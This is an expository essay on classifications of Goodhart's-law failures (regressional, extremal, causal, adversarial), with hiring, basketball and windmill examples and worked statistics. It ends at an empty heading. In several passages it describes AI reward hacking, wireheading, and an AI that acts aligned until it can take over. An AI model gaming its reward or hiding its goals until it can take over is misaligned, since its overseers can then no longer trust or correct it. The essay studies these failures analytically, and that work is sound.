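# Taxonomies of Goodhart failure modes and whether they are complete

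## What is a Goodhart failure, and what would a good classification of them do?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a quantity which tracks something people want tends to stop tracking it once they use that quantity to guide their decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who was discussing the money supply as an economist at the Bank of England in the 1970s. Writers on schools, hospitals, scientific publishing and artificial intelligence have since applied it to failures that often have quite different causes. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that at least four mechanisms were involved. He and David Manheim then gave each of the four a simple mathematical model, and divided some into subtypes, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

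### Hiring by test score

A company has many more applicants than jobs. It wants people who will do the work well, but nobody can observe that before they start, so it gives every applicant a written test and hires the highest scorers. Job performance is the company's goal, G. The test score is its proxy, or metric, M. The company, which sets and uses the proxy, is the regulator; the applicants, who have aims of their own, are agents. Optimization is anything the company does to get higher values of M, such as raising the pass mark, advertising more widely or coaching candidates.

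The discrepancy is M minus G, the amount by which a score overstates (or understates) a person's performance. Subtraction makes sense only if both quantities share a scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against relying on numerical similarity between a proxy and its target, particularly when their units differ. In this example, the company therefore converts each score into a predicted performance rating.

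Some discrepancy between a proxy and its goal is almost unavoidable. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* attributes it to practical limits: a standardized test can include only so many questions, and information about long-term outcomes arrives too late for the decision. For example, a two-hour test can't measure whether someone will still be careful in their third year.

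For example, suppose performance among the applicants follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the test adds an independent error with an average of zero and the same spread. If the company hires the top-scoring tenth, the average hire has a score of about 75 but a performance of about 62, because a high score is partly ability and partly luck. The company will be disappointed if it took the scores at face value, but it has still done much better than the average of 50 it would have got by hiring at random.

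Garrabrant calls the failure caused by luck regressional, and the same company could run into the other three kinds. The very highest scorers might be people who do little except take tests (extremal). The company might coach candidates in test technique and find them no better at the job (causal). Applicants might buy the answers (adversarial).

### Two wordings of the law

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary control, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the original paper, called the experience of running it troublesome. Central banks in several countries were then targeting whichever measure of the money supply had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney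 that this accorded with "Goodhart's Law", which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a first-person account that a central-banking blog posted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

The version most people quote is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

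These claims differ because Goodhart's is about the relationship between two quantities, while Strathern's is about how well one quantity works as a measurement. The money-supply figures of 1975 may have been accurate counts of money even though their link with incomes was gone. Strathern was thinking of examinations. In the passage reproduced in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, she goes on to argue that the more people expect a given exam result, the less the exam distinguishes one candidate from another. If all the applicants to the company cram until they score 95, the score has failed in Strathern's sense, whether or not it ever predicted performance.

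Neither sentence is true without exceptions. The writer Dan Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is also a very good measure of progress towards eliminating smallpox. In both cases the target is the goal itself, so there is no relationship between a proxy and the goal that could collapse. A follow-up post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, adds that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets as such. One reader objected that officials can count only the smallpox cases that are detected and reported, and can lower that count by testing less. The objection is fair, and it makes the difference between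 a goal and a proxy a matter of degree. Typing speed is close to what a firm wants from a typist, much closer than a general test score is to what it wants from a manager.

The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment*, offers hand-washing as a counterexample to Goodhart's own wording of the law. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and this correlation held after governments pressed people to wash their hands. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds a qualification that seems to be needed, which is that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when someone collected the data. The hand-washing correlation doesn't depend on them in this way, because germs do not respond to hygiene policy, whereas the link between test scores and job performance held in years when applicants had no special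 reason to prepare for the test.

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition is closer to Goodhart's than to Strathern's. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship between the optimizer's intended goal and the proxy used for it. They add in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, since nobody had formally laid out those terms.

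The word "collapse" is ambiguous. In the hiring example, the correlation between score and performance falls from about 0.71 among all applicants to about 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth, although neither the test nor the people have changed. Each score is still performance plus the same kind of error, and the correlation is lower because the company is looking at a narrower range of scores. Someone who takes "collapse" to mean that the underlying rule has broken will not count this as a Goodhart effect, which removes one of the four categories.

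The relationship between a metric and a goal can also collapse without making the outcome worse. Manheim and Garrabrant's opening paragraph introduces a second criterion when it describes metrics used to the point where more optimization is "ineffective or harmful". Work on reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on its reward or test without doing what its designers intended, often uses a narrower criterion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which optimizing the proxy makes performance on the true objective fall. The company with its 62-point hires would not count as a failure by that standard. Whether a list of failures is complete therefore depends on how failure is defined, and the discussion below uses Manheim and Garrabrant's definition.

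### Selection and intervention

Selection means choosing among existing options by their proxy value, without changing them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, every possible state s of a system has a goal value G(s) and a proxy value M(s). The regulator cannot act on G(s), so it admits only the states where M(s) is at least a threshold c. In the hiring example, c is the pass mark. Raising it makes the company more selective but doesn't change any applicant's score or ability.

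Intervention means acting on the world to change the proxy's value. A company that coaches its candidates is intervening, and so is a recruiter who alters a mark. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the proxy without teaching the pupils anything.

Evidence that justifies selecting on a proxy may not justify intervening on it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Days when people carry umbrellas tend to be wet, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. In causal notation, E[G | M = m] is the average of the goal G among cases that happen to have proxy value m, while E[G | do(M = m)] is its average when somebody sets the proxy M to m. With the numbers above, applicants who earn a score of 70 have an average performance of 60, but if a recruiter writes 70 on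 papers picked at random, the applicants who wrote those papers have an average performance of 50.

The company can estimate only the figure of 60 from past records of scores and performance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference population does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected target value. It recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions that the proxy will guide.

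Two of the four categories depend on the distinction between selection and intervention. Extremal failures can arise from selection alone, when choosing high values of M leads to unfamiliar cases. Causal failures require an intervention. Garrabrant's simple test for them is whether they disappear when one samples a case with a high proxy value instead of making the proxy high. Choosing between finished algorithms by their results on test inputs cannot produce a causal failure, because the choice does not change how any of the algorithms performs.

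In practice, one party's selection often provokes another party's intervention. If the company applies a pass mark to last year's stored scores, it is only selecting. But if it announces the pass mark in advance, applicants will try to raise their scores, which is intervention. *Proxyeconomics* argues more generally that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. So whether a case counts as selection or intervention can depend on whose actions we describe.

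### What to sort by, and how to judge the result

Suppose an applicant buys a leaked copy of a hiring test, gets the highest score, and turns out to be very bad at the job. There are several ways to classify this failure.

Garrabrant classifies failures by mechanism, which makes the leaked test adversarial, because an agent exploited the company's use of the proxy. Other principles are possible. Manheim (2023) returned to these problems in *Building less-flawed metrics* and sorted them by what goes wrong when people choose and use a metric. He lists four causes: the difficulty of finding suitable data, imperfect correlation, misuse of correlations in ways that create perverse incentives, and confusion about the goal. The leaked test would fit most naturally under perverse incentives.

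A classification can also sort failures by who is responsible, such as the applicant, whoever leaked the paper or the manager who reused it. *TASRA*, a 2023 taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, does this. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes TASRA's scope as accountability and its basis as fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it.

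Who is responsible for a failure is a separate question from where the fault lies. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which cites the four-way classification, identifies the proxy with the evaluator, the component of a system that scores the work. It treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents whose work is scored. Davies makes a similar point about schools, calling "teaching to the test" an upside-down description of "not testing for the outcomes you want". On this view, the applicant's dishonesty matters less than the fact that the company set a test whose answers were worth stealing.

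A classification can also sort failures by severity. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is mainly about strong Goodhart effects, in which further optimization damages the goal, rather than weak ones, in which it only stops helping. Another option is to group failures that have the same fix. For example, setting new questions every year would deal with the leaked paper but not with lucky guesses, so those two failures would go in different groups.

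These principles group cases differently, so two classifications can put the same case under different headings without either being wrong. We can still judge any classification by three tests.

- **Are the categories mutually exclusive?** They are if no case falls into two. Much depends on what counts as one case. An applicant who bought half the answers and guessed the rest luckily has supplied two failures, and one can count them separately. The real difficulty is a single failure that fits two definitions.
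- **Are they exhaustive?** They are if every case falls into at least one, given some prior definition of what a case is.
- **Are they useful?** Someone who knows the category should choose a better response than someone who knows only that the proxy failed. Sorting failures by the weekday on which they came to light is exclusive and exhaustive, and it helps nobody.

How strictly to apply the first two tests depends on the kind of classification. Garrabrant's 2017 post lists "(at least) four" mechanisms, a phrase that Manheim and Garrabrant quote and Demski and Garrabrant repeat. Demski and Garrabrant also discuss systems that seize control of their own source of reward, and leave open whether that is one of the four types or a fifth. A new mechanism extends such a list without refuting it. The fair questions are whether each mechanism is real, whether it differs from the others, and how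 much of what actually goes wrong the list already covers.

A logical partition makes a bolder claim, that every case has exactly one answer to a chosen question. It may then divide the cases under each answer with another question. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) aims for an exhaustive taxonomy of this kind and organizes its analysis around a decision tree. A single case that fits no branch, or two at once, refutes a partition. But completeness is easy to achieve and doesn't make a partition useful. The question "Did another agent's response cause the failure?" divides all Goodhart failures into two groups, but the "no" group would include lucky guesses, useless coaching and freakish top scorers, which have little in common and call for different responses.

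Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories are not based on any single question of this sort. They describe regressional and extremal failures in terms of statistics, causal failures in terms of causal structure, and adversarial failures in terms of who is involved. The applicant with the stolen answers fits the causal description because the score rose without any rise in ability, and the adversarial one because the applicant is an agent with a different goal. This overlap would disqualify the categories as a partition, but in a list of mechanisms it may mean only that two entries describe different aspects of the same event.

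## What are the four categories?

Garrabrant illustrated all four categories with height and basketball ability. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, so a team that knows nothing else about its candidates could use height (M) as a proxy for ability (G). The definitions and examples from Garrabrant's 2017 post also appear in *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the 2018 paper.

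### Regressional Goodhart

Selecting for a high proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for the difference between the proxy and the goal. When Garrabrant was writing, the best basketball player in the world was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 metres) tall, and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not be as good. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a team that drafts players on height alone. Like the company that hires by test score, this team will be disappointed if it expects its players to be as exceptional in ability as they are in height.

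Lewis (2015) had already explained, in *Why the tails come apart*, why the tallest players aren't the best ones. In Lewis's toy example, wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. None of the ten is likely to be extremely conscientious as well, but a few of the 500 will be, and the richest of those few will probably be richer than any of the ten. The ten are still richer on average, so someone who has to bet on one person knowing only everyone's intelligence should bet on one of the ten, while expecting the richest person to be somebody else.

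Manheim and Garrabrant model this as M = G + noise, where the noise is random error. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, works through a case with 2,000 health programmes. Their true quality, G, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A trial of each programme adds an independent error from the same distribution, which gives the score, M. If a programme scores 4, its quality and its error add up to 4. Because both follow the same distribution, each accounts for half of the score on average, so the programme's expected quality is 2.

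For bell curves centred on zero, the general rule is:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

With both variances at 1, the fraction is a half. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9 and the fraction falls to a tenth, so a score of 10 implies an expected quality of 1. The trials are unbiased in the usual sense, because a programme with a quality of 0.7 would average 0.7 if researchers tested it many times. The shortfall appears when someone infers quality from the score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate.

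Height and ability have no common unit, so we can't subtract one from the other, but we can compare how many standard deviations each is from its average. To predict ability from height, we multiply by the correlation. Lewis multiplies by the squared correlation, R², which exaggerates how far ability falls short of height. If height explained half the variance in ability (an R² of 0.5), the correlation would be about 0.71. We should then expect people four standard deviations above average in height to be about 2.8 above average in ability, rather than the 2 that Lewis gives.

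In Neyman's first example, selecting for higher scores still raises expected quality. A programme that scores 5 has an expected quality of 2.5, so the top scorer remains the best choice even though its score overstates its quality. Garrabrant calls regressional failure by far the most benign of the four, and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same.

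How benign regressional Goodhart is depends on the errors. Neyman also considers a mixture of precise and noisy trials. A score of 6 from a trial whose error has a standard deviation of 3 implies an expected quality of 0.6, while a score of 2 from a precise trial implies 1, so the option with the lower score is the better choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an error that is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. If quality has a variance of 1, an option that scores −8 almost certainly has a quality of 2, and one that scores 10.5 has a quality of 0.5. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, find that the even split between quality and luck can also fail when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are not so rare. All these cases fit M = G + noise, so regressional failures are not always mild.

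### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the usual relationship between proxy and goal fails at extreme proxy values. Those cases may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed the relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres) tall. He had a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Anyone who predicted his basketball ability from the usual relationship between height and ability would have expected a superb player.

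Garrabrant's other example is sugar. Humans evolved to like sugar because, when it was scarce, it went together with nutrition and survival, and now they eat enough of it to damage their health. One reader objected that sugar is still a good signal of calories, and that people have passed the point where more calories help. Garrabrant replied that the category was partly meant for such cases. He wanted to include only cases in which optimizing the proxy makes it so large that people end up outside the range they learned from, not every case in which the world differs from the data.

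Lewis had considered a similar explanation under the heading "too much of a good thing". Being very tall might make a player less agile, for example. Lewis guessed that such hidden trade-offs were common but thought it would be strange if every pair of correlated quantities had one, and so preferred the counting argument as the general explanation. Garrabrant includes both, classing hidden trade-offs as extremal and the counting argument as regressional.

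Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two subtypes. In model insufficiency, the regulator's model of how M relates to G is a good approximation in the ordinary range but omits something that dominates after optimization. Suppose G = M − 0.05M². When M is between 0 and 2, G stays within 10% of M, so someone with data from that range could reasonably conclude that the two are equal. But G peaks at 5 when M is 10 and falls back to 0 when M is 20.

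In a change of regime, a different rule takes over once the system crosses some boundary. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, says this happens under conditions that optimization creates and nobody has observed. Wadlow probably belongs here, because his height had a different cause from a typical tall player's. A gradual loss of agility with height would instead be model insufficiency.

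Garrabrant's mathematical example starts from a two-variable bell curve in which M and G are correlated. He then removes every point outside a large circle, so that M² + G² is less than some number n. The circle represents a limit on what is possible. If we draw more and more points and always keep the one with the highest M, both M and G improve at first. But after enough draws, we find a point at the edge of the circle where M is as high as it can be and G is close to 0. Garrabrant's post mistakenly puts this point near M = n. The circle M² + G² = n has a radius of √n, so the point is near M = √n.

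For example, suppose M and G each have a variance of 1 before the cut, with a correlation of 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 5 (so n is 25). Without the circle, the average G for a given M would be 0.8M. The circle limits G to at most √(25 − M²).

| M | Average G without the circle | Largest possible G | Average G inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.6 |
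| 4.9 | 3.9 | about 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 (the edge) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The average G peaks at about 2.7, when M is just under 3.7, then falls as M increases. A regulator is unlikely to notice this in ordinary data. The circle removes so few points that the measured correlation is still about 0.8, and fewer than one point in 100,000 has an M above 4. Demski and Garrabrant find extremal failures especially worrying because weak optimization may give no sign that the proxy is about to fail.

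The example also shows that the two categories are distinct. If we remove the circle, the extremal failure disappears, because the average G then always rises with M. The regressional shortfall remains, since an M of 4 still comes with an average G of only 3.2.

Manheim and Garrabrant's simpler model of a change of regime has one constant gap between M and G below a boundary and a different constant gap above it. Suppose M equals G up to a boundary of 10 and exceeds G by 4 beyond it. As M passes 10, G drops from 10 to 6. G then rises in step with M, returning to 10 when M is 14 and reaching 16 when M is 20. A regulator who pushes M past 14 therefore ends up with a higher G than one who stopped at the boundary. The model describes a single loss rather than a proxy that becomes steadily more harmful to optimize.

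Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics* has a model that does describe steady harm. Above the boundary the metric reverses direction, so M equals its boundary value minus G. With a boundary of 10, an M of 11 means a G of −1, and an M of 20 means a G of −10. To decide whether to stop, a regulator therefore needs to know which way G moves above the boundary, not just that the regime has changed.

### Causal Goodhart

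Garrabrant's basketball example reverses the roles of height and skill, making height the goal and skill the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up the game. Height contributes to skill but skill doesn't affect height, so practice improves the person's skill without making them taller. A reader suggested a version that keeps height as the proxy, in which a college team in the early 1900s gives all its players high-heeled shoes and gets slower players with more foot injuries.

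In the 2017 definition, a causal failure can happen when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so intervening on the proxy may not affect the goal. Such a correlation arises if the goal causes the proxy, or if a third factor causes both. As long as nobody intervenes on the proxy, a high proxy value is good evidence of a high goal value.

Garrabrant thought most of the examples he found sounded silly, like eating caviar to become rich, and he couldn't think of a good one from AI. *Building less-flawed metrics* has a more plausible example, in which a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and tells the class that part of their grade will depend on how many they ask. The students are then likely to ask questions that get in the way of learning.

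Manheim and Garrabrant name three kinds of intervention that can produce causal failures: shared-cause intervention, intermediary intervention and metric manipulation. One of their examples, a windmill, can illustrate the first two.

In shared-cause intervention, the proxy and the goal both depend on a third factor, and someone changes the proxy without changing that factor. Wind drives both windmills and sailing boats, for example, so a mill's speed is a fair guide to the boats' speed. But turning the mill with a motor does not make the boats faster. Suppose the wind has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the mill's speed M and the boats' speed G each equal the wind plus independent noise with a variance of 1. G averages 2 on days when M reaches 4 without a motor, but 0 when a motor sets M to 4.

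If someone could instead hold the wind itself at a constant 2, both M and G would average 2, which is better for the sailors than before. But any remaining day-to-day differences in M would be noise unrelated to G, so the correlation would collapse even though the goal improved. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, this is a Goodhart effect, although few people would call it a failure.

In intermediary intervention, there is a step between the proxy and the goal. Suppose villagers want wind to dry their crops, and judge how much they have had by how much flour the mill has ground. The wind turns the sails, which turn the millstone that grinds the flour. If the villagers harness an ox to the millstone, they will get more flour but no more wind. The path can also run from the proxy to the goal. Coming to class, for example, helps students only if they pay attention. *Building less-flawed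 metrics* points out that measuring attendance may bring in students who sleep through the lesson or disrupt it.

Metric manipulation changes the value of the proxy directly, as when the teacher alters pupils' grades. It is the easiest of the three to recognize, because the person doing it usually knows they haven't advanced the goal.

The definition of causal Goodhart changed between the post and the paper. In the 2017 post, the correlation between the proxy and the goal had never been causal, and intervening only revealed this. In the paper, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the two. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, reserves "causal Goodhart" for actions that change the causal structure itself. A regulator who is wrong about what causes what may instead suffer a regressional or an extremal failure. Manheim's example of causal Goodhart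 is a regulator who removes birds because they eat crops, without considering that the birds also eat other pests.

The example does not fit the distinction well. The birds were eating pests before anyone removed them, so the regulator seems to have misunderstood an existing causal structure. The same post calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding", but Manheim and Garrabrant write that it can come from a misunderstanding without requiring one. When a reader asked for a true causal case, Manheim described a person who asks an AI for a glass of water. The AI knows that water can be ordinary or heavy, and serves equal amounts of each. Manheim added that the person should have specified the goal differently, so this sounds more like a badly stated goal than a changed relationship.

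Some cases count under one definition and not the other. Carrying an umbrella to make it rain counts under both, because an umbrella that someone carries every day also stops being a sign of rain. The birds are harder to fit under the 2017 definition, because birds do eat crops, so the link between birds and lost crops was causal. The later definition is broader because it can include a proxy that does affect the goal, if the intervention also affects the goal in some other way.

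Later writing did not settle on one version. MIRI's announcement of the paper still gives the 2017 definition. *Robust Delegation*, a web version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's work published by MIRI, also uses it, describing a correlation that "was not causal in the right way". *Multiparty Dynamics* combines the two versions under the name "causal model failure", in which an agent acts on a model that misrepresents causes, and its interventions break the structure that the model relies on. In most of these cases, an intervention raises the proxy by a path that does not raise the goal.

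More recent work also treats causality as central. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, call it one of the central questions in efforts to formalize the law. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues that a proxy should be judged by whether proposed improvements in it match improvements in the target, rather than by its correlation with the target, and that optimization stops being useful once the improvements no longer match. By this standard, the windmill's speed was a bad proxy to optimize from the beginning, however closely it followed the speed of the boats.

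### Adversarial Goodhart

Aspiring basketball players sometimes lie about their height. One professional, Collins, told The New York Times in 2003 that in his junior year he had told Stanford's sports publicist he wanted to be seven feet tall, and "it's been 7 feet ever since". A more honest method is to stretch upside down and be measured first thing in the morning, which a chiropractor told the newspaper might add an inch and a half.

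In Garrabrant's definition, optimizing a proxy gives adversaries a reason to tie their own goal to it, which destroys the proxy's correlation with the regulator's goal. His model adds an agent whose goal, W, differs from the regulator's goal, G. Both goals depend on the same limited resources, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. Once the agent knows that the regulator selects for high values of the proxy, M, it tries to ensure that the options with a high M are the ones with a high W, and these are then no longer the ones with a high G.

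Suppose a city is choosing between two designs for a road. The first has a quality (G) of 5 and would earn the contractor a profit (W) of 1. The second has a quality of 1 and would earn a profit of 5. The city's scoring system correctly scores their quality as 5 and 1. Then the contractor finds out how the scoring works and adds features to the second design that raise its score to 6 without making it a better road. The city chooses it and gets a road with a quality of 1. No amount of past data would have revealed the problem, because the scores were accurate until the contractor had a reason to change them.

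Garrabrant assumes that the two goals are opposed, but they only need to differ. A player who exaggerates his height wants a place on the team whether or not he is the best candidate. That is enough to make him misreport the proxy, even though he doesn't want the team to lose.

Garrabrant considered this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and Demski and Garrabrant say people most often interpret the law this way. The category also covers non-human agents. Garrabrant's example is an AI system that does what humans want until it has the power to take over, then pursues its own goals. Here G is doing what humans want forever, M is doing what humans want while the system is too weak to take over, and W is whatever the system would do with its power.

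The optimization itself can produce the adversary. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large and varied enough set of options is bound to find some that carry out adversarial strategies. For example, someone searching for a computer program that scores well on a test might find one that is pursuing a different goal. On this view, a regulator with no competitors, applicants or contractors can still face an adversarial failure.

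Manheim and Garrabrant later divided the adversarial category into subtypes, including adversarial misalignment, Campbell's law and the cobra effect. The subtypes differ in how the agent responds to the regulator and in whether the regulator has given the agent an incentive.

### The order and number of the categories

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four failures start to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Regressional failure does seem to come first, since it needs only an imperfect proxy and some selection. The rest of the order is less convincing. A player can add an inch to his height as soon as one scout asks for it, whereas in the bounded example above someone might have to draw 100,000 points before anything unusual happened. Demski and Garrabrant put adversarial failures last because adversaries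 will want to wait until testing is over before they manipulate a proxy, and because a search produces adversaries only when it is powerful. Both reasons apply better to a patient, calculating AI system than to most job applicants.

The number of categories is also less definite than the usual phrase "the four categories" suggests. Garrabrant's "(at least) four" allowed for more, whereas *Multiparty Dynamics* mentions in passing the "completeness" of the categorization. But Manheim counts a different four there: regressional failure, two kinds of extremal failure, and causal failure. These are the ways a single optimizer can go wrong. He treats adversarial failures separately, with other failures that involve more than one agent.

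## Do the four categories exclude one another?

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the forms "often occur together", and they do not claim that the categories exclude one another. They say it is still useful to define each one separately. The important question is how often a single failure fits two of the definitions.

### Regressional and extremal

One reader of Garrabrant's 2017 post would have classified Lewis's explanation of why the tallest players aren't the best as extremal, and asked whether extremal failure was just a special case of regressional failure. Garrabrant replied that it was not, but that nobody can separate the two completely because regressional error is always present. The circle example contained both. Extremal failure normally comes with regressional failure, which often occurs alone.

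Garrabrant defines regressional failure as selecting partly for the difference between the proxy and the goal, which creates another overlap. The earlier extremal example, G = M − 0.05M², has no noise. But M minus G is 0.05M², which grows from 0.2 when M is 2 to 20 when M is 20, so selecting for a high M also selects for the difference. Read literally, the definition covers almost any failure that selection can produce. The narrower model, M = G + noise, keeps regressional and extremal failure separate.

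Demski and Garrabrant relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the distinction between interpolation (estimating within the range of one's data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). The comparison works well for Robert Wadlow's extraordinary height, but less well when the data thin out gradually.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of the difficulty. A language model can give three answers to a question, and a reward model scores them in place of a human judge.

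| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability (G) | Reward (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the answers the model ordinarily gives, the correlation between M and G is about 0.88. But an optimizer that always picks the highest reward will pick the third answer, which is the worst. We could call this regressional, because selection favoured an answer whose reward contains a large error, or extremal, because the usual relationship between M and G fails for an answer that hardly ever occurs. A developer who reads ten sampled answers has an 82% chance of never seeing the third one, so for that developer it probably lies outside the observed range. For a developer who reads 200, the chance is about 2%. The category therefore depends partly on how much data the developer collected, even though the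 answers and their rewards are the same.

*A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* applies the categories to agreement as a proxy for good reasoning. Someone who relies on this proxy may overrate people who share their training, which the post calls a regressional error. Taken to its limit, the proxy would favour an identical copy of oneself, which the post calls an extremal error. The post concedes that these are the same type of error, with a "whopping quantitative distinction" between them. It keeps both names because only the warning about people with the same training is useful.

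One reader of that post proposed a distinction that would make regressional and extremal failure mutually exclusive, but it misdescribes regressional failure. Under this proposal, a proxy suffers from regressional failure if it stops working as soon as people optimize for it, and from extremal failure if it works until its values get very high. In regressional failure, however, a higher proxy value usually still means a higher goal value. The reader's example, someone who keeps an empty email inbox by automatically deleting every message, fits the causal category better because it is an intervention on the proxy.

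*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) draws yet another distinction, calling a failure regressional if the correlation degrades under optimization and extremal if further optimization makes the outcome worse. Its regressional example is a coding agent that, when told to make a program fast, writes fast code that nobody can maintain. Speed correlated with good engineering under normal effort but not under hard optimization, which is close to Garrabrant's description of an extremal failure. The 2026 definitions classify failures by how much damage they do, while Garrabrant's classify them by the source of the error.

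### Causal and the other two statistical categories

Causal failure has a clearer boundary because it depends on what the regulator does. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, a regulator who only selects cannot suffer a causal failure, even if the regulator is wrong about what causes what.

For example, the same mistake about a test can lead to a regressional, extremal or causal failure. Suppose a company believes that its test measures ability plus a little luck, but scores also depend on reading speed, which has nothing to do with the job. Let ability and luck each have a variance of 1 and reading speed a variance of 2, with all three independent and following bell curves centred on zero. The company thinks ability accounts for half of a high score, so it expects an applicant who scores 4 to have an ability of 2. Ability actually accounts for only a quarter, because 1 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.25,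 so the applicant's expected ability is 1. Reading speed acts as extra noise here, so the failure is regressional. If reading speed instead made little difference to ordinary scores but dominated the very highest, the failure would be extremal. If the company gave applicants speed-reading lessons to raise their scores, the failure would be causal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) does not follow this rule. It treats causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and allows for causal failure that arises from selection alone.

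Even if we accept the rule, some failures are both causal and extremal, because an intervention can push a system out of its familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant's first example of a causal failure is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The failure would disappear if the regulator only chose among sites and built nothing, or if the regulator built just a few mills, as people had done when they collected the data. The two definitions don't specify which of these facts should decide the category.

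Demski and Garrabrant have the same difficulty classifying wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal. They suggest that it might be extremal or causal, and both descriptions are accurate. It is extremal because ordinary actions leave the signal alone while the highest-scoring ones tend to tamper with it, and causal because the system's intervention breaks the link between the signal and the behaviour people wanted.

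### Adversarial and the rest

The adversarial category overlaps with the other three by construction. Manheim and Garrabrant write that other agents create their effects "following any of the earlier paradigms". An agent who wants to defeat a proxy must use one of the methods that the other categories describe.

The applicant with the stolen answers used a causal method. Another applicant could exploit luck if the company accepts the best of five attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, as in the original hiring example. The best attempt will then overstate the applicant's performance by about 11.6 points on average. The applicant has selected the luckiest score without altering any, so this is a regressional failure that an agent has made worse. An agent can also produce extremal failures. Manheim mentions chess programs that learn to choose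 the openings their opponent plays worst, which may well be positions unlike those the opponent learned from.

Manheim and Garrabrant's own adversarial subtypes overlap with the other three categories. The cobra effect takes its name from a story in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the normal version as a form of causal Goodhart, and add a non-causal version that works through extremal or regressional failure. A failure can therefore be adversarial because of who caused it and also causal, extremal or regressional because of how it happened.

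Agents also respond to proxies in ways that do no harm. An applicant who hears about a test may study and become better at the job. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives the example of an employer who rewards punctuality, which may or may not make workers more productive. The paper proves that anyone who successfully designs incentives for real improvement must have solved a non-trivial causal inference problem. So to tell whether an agent has gamed a proxy, we often have to determine whether the agent raised it by a path that also raises the goal, which is the question that defines the causal category.

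Cases without a hostile agent can be especially hard to classify. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a well-meaning manager who treats agreement as a sign of good reasoning. People agree more with their boss, so gaining power seems to improve everyone's reasoning, and the manager seeks more power. The post's classification of power changed from adversarial to causal to regressional, then back to adversarial. At least two of these labels are defensible. The case is adversarial in that the staff have their own reasons to agree with the boss, and causal in that the manager's power raises agreement without improving anyone's reasoning.

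### The objection about vocabulary

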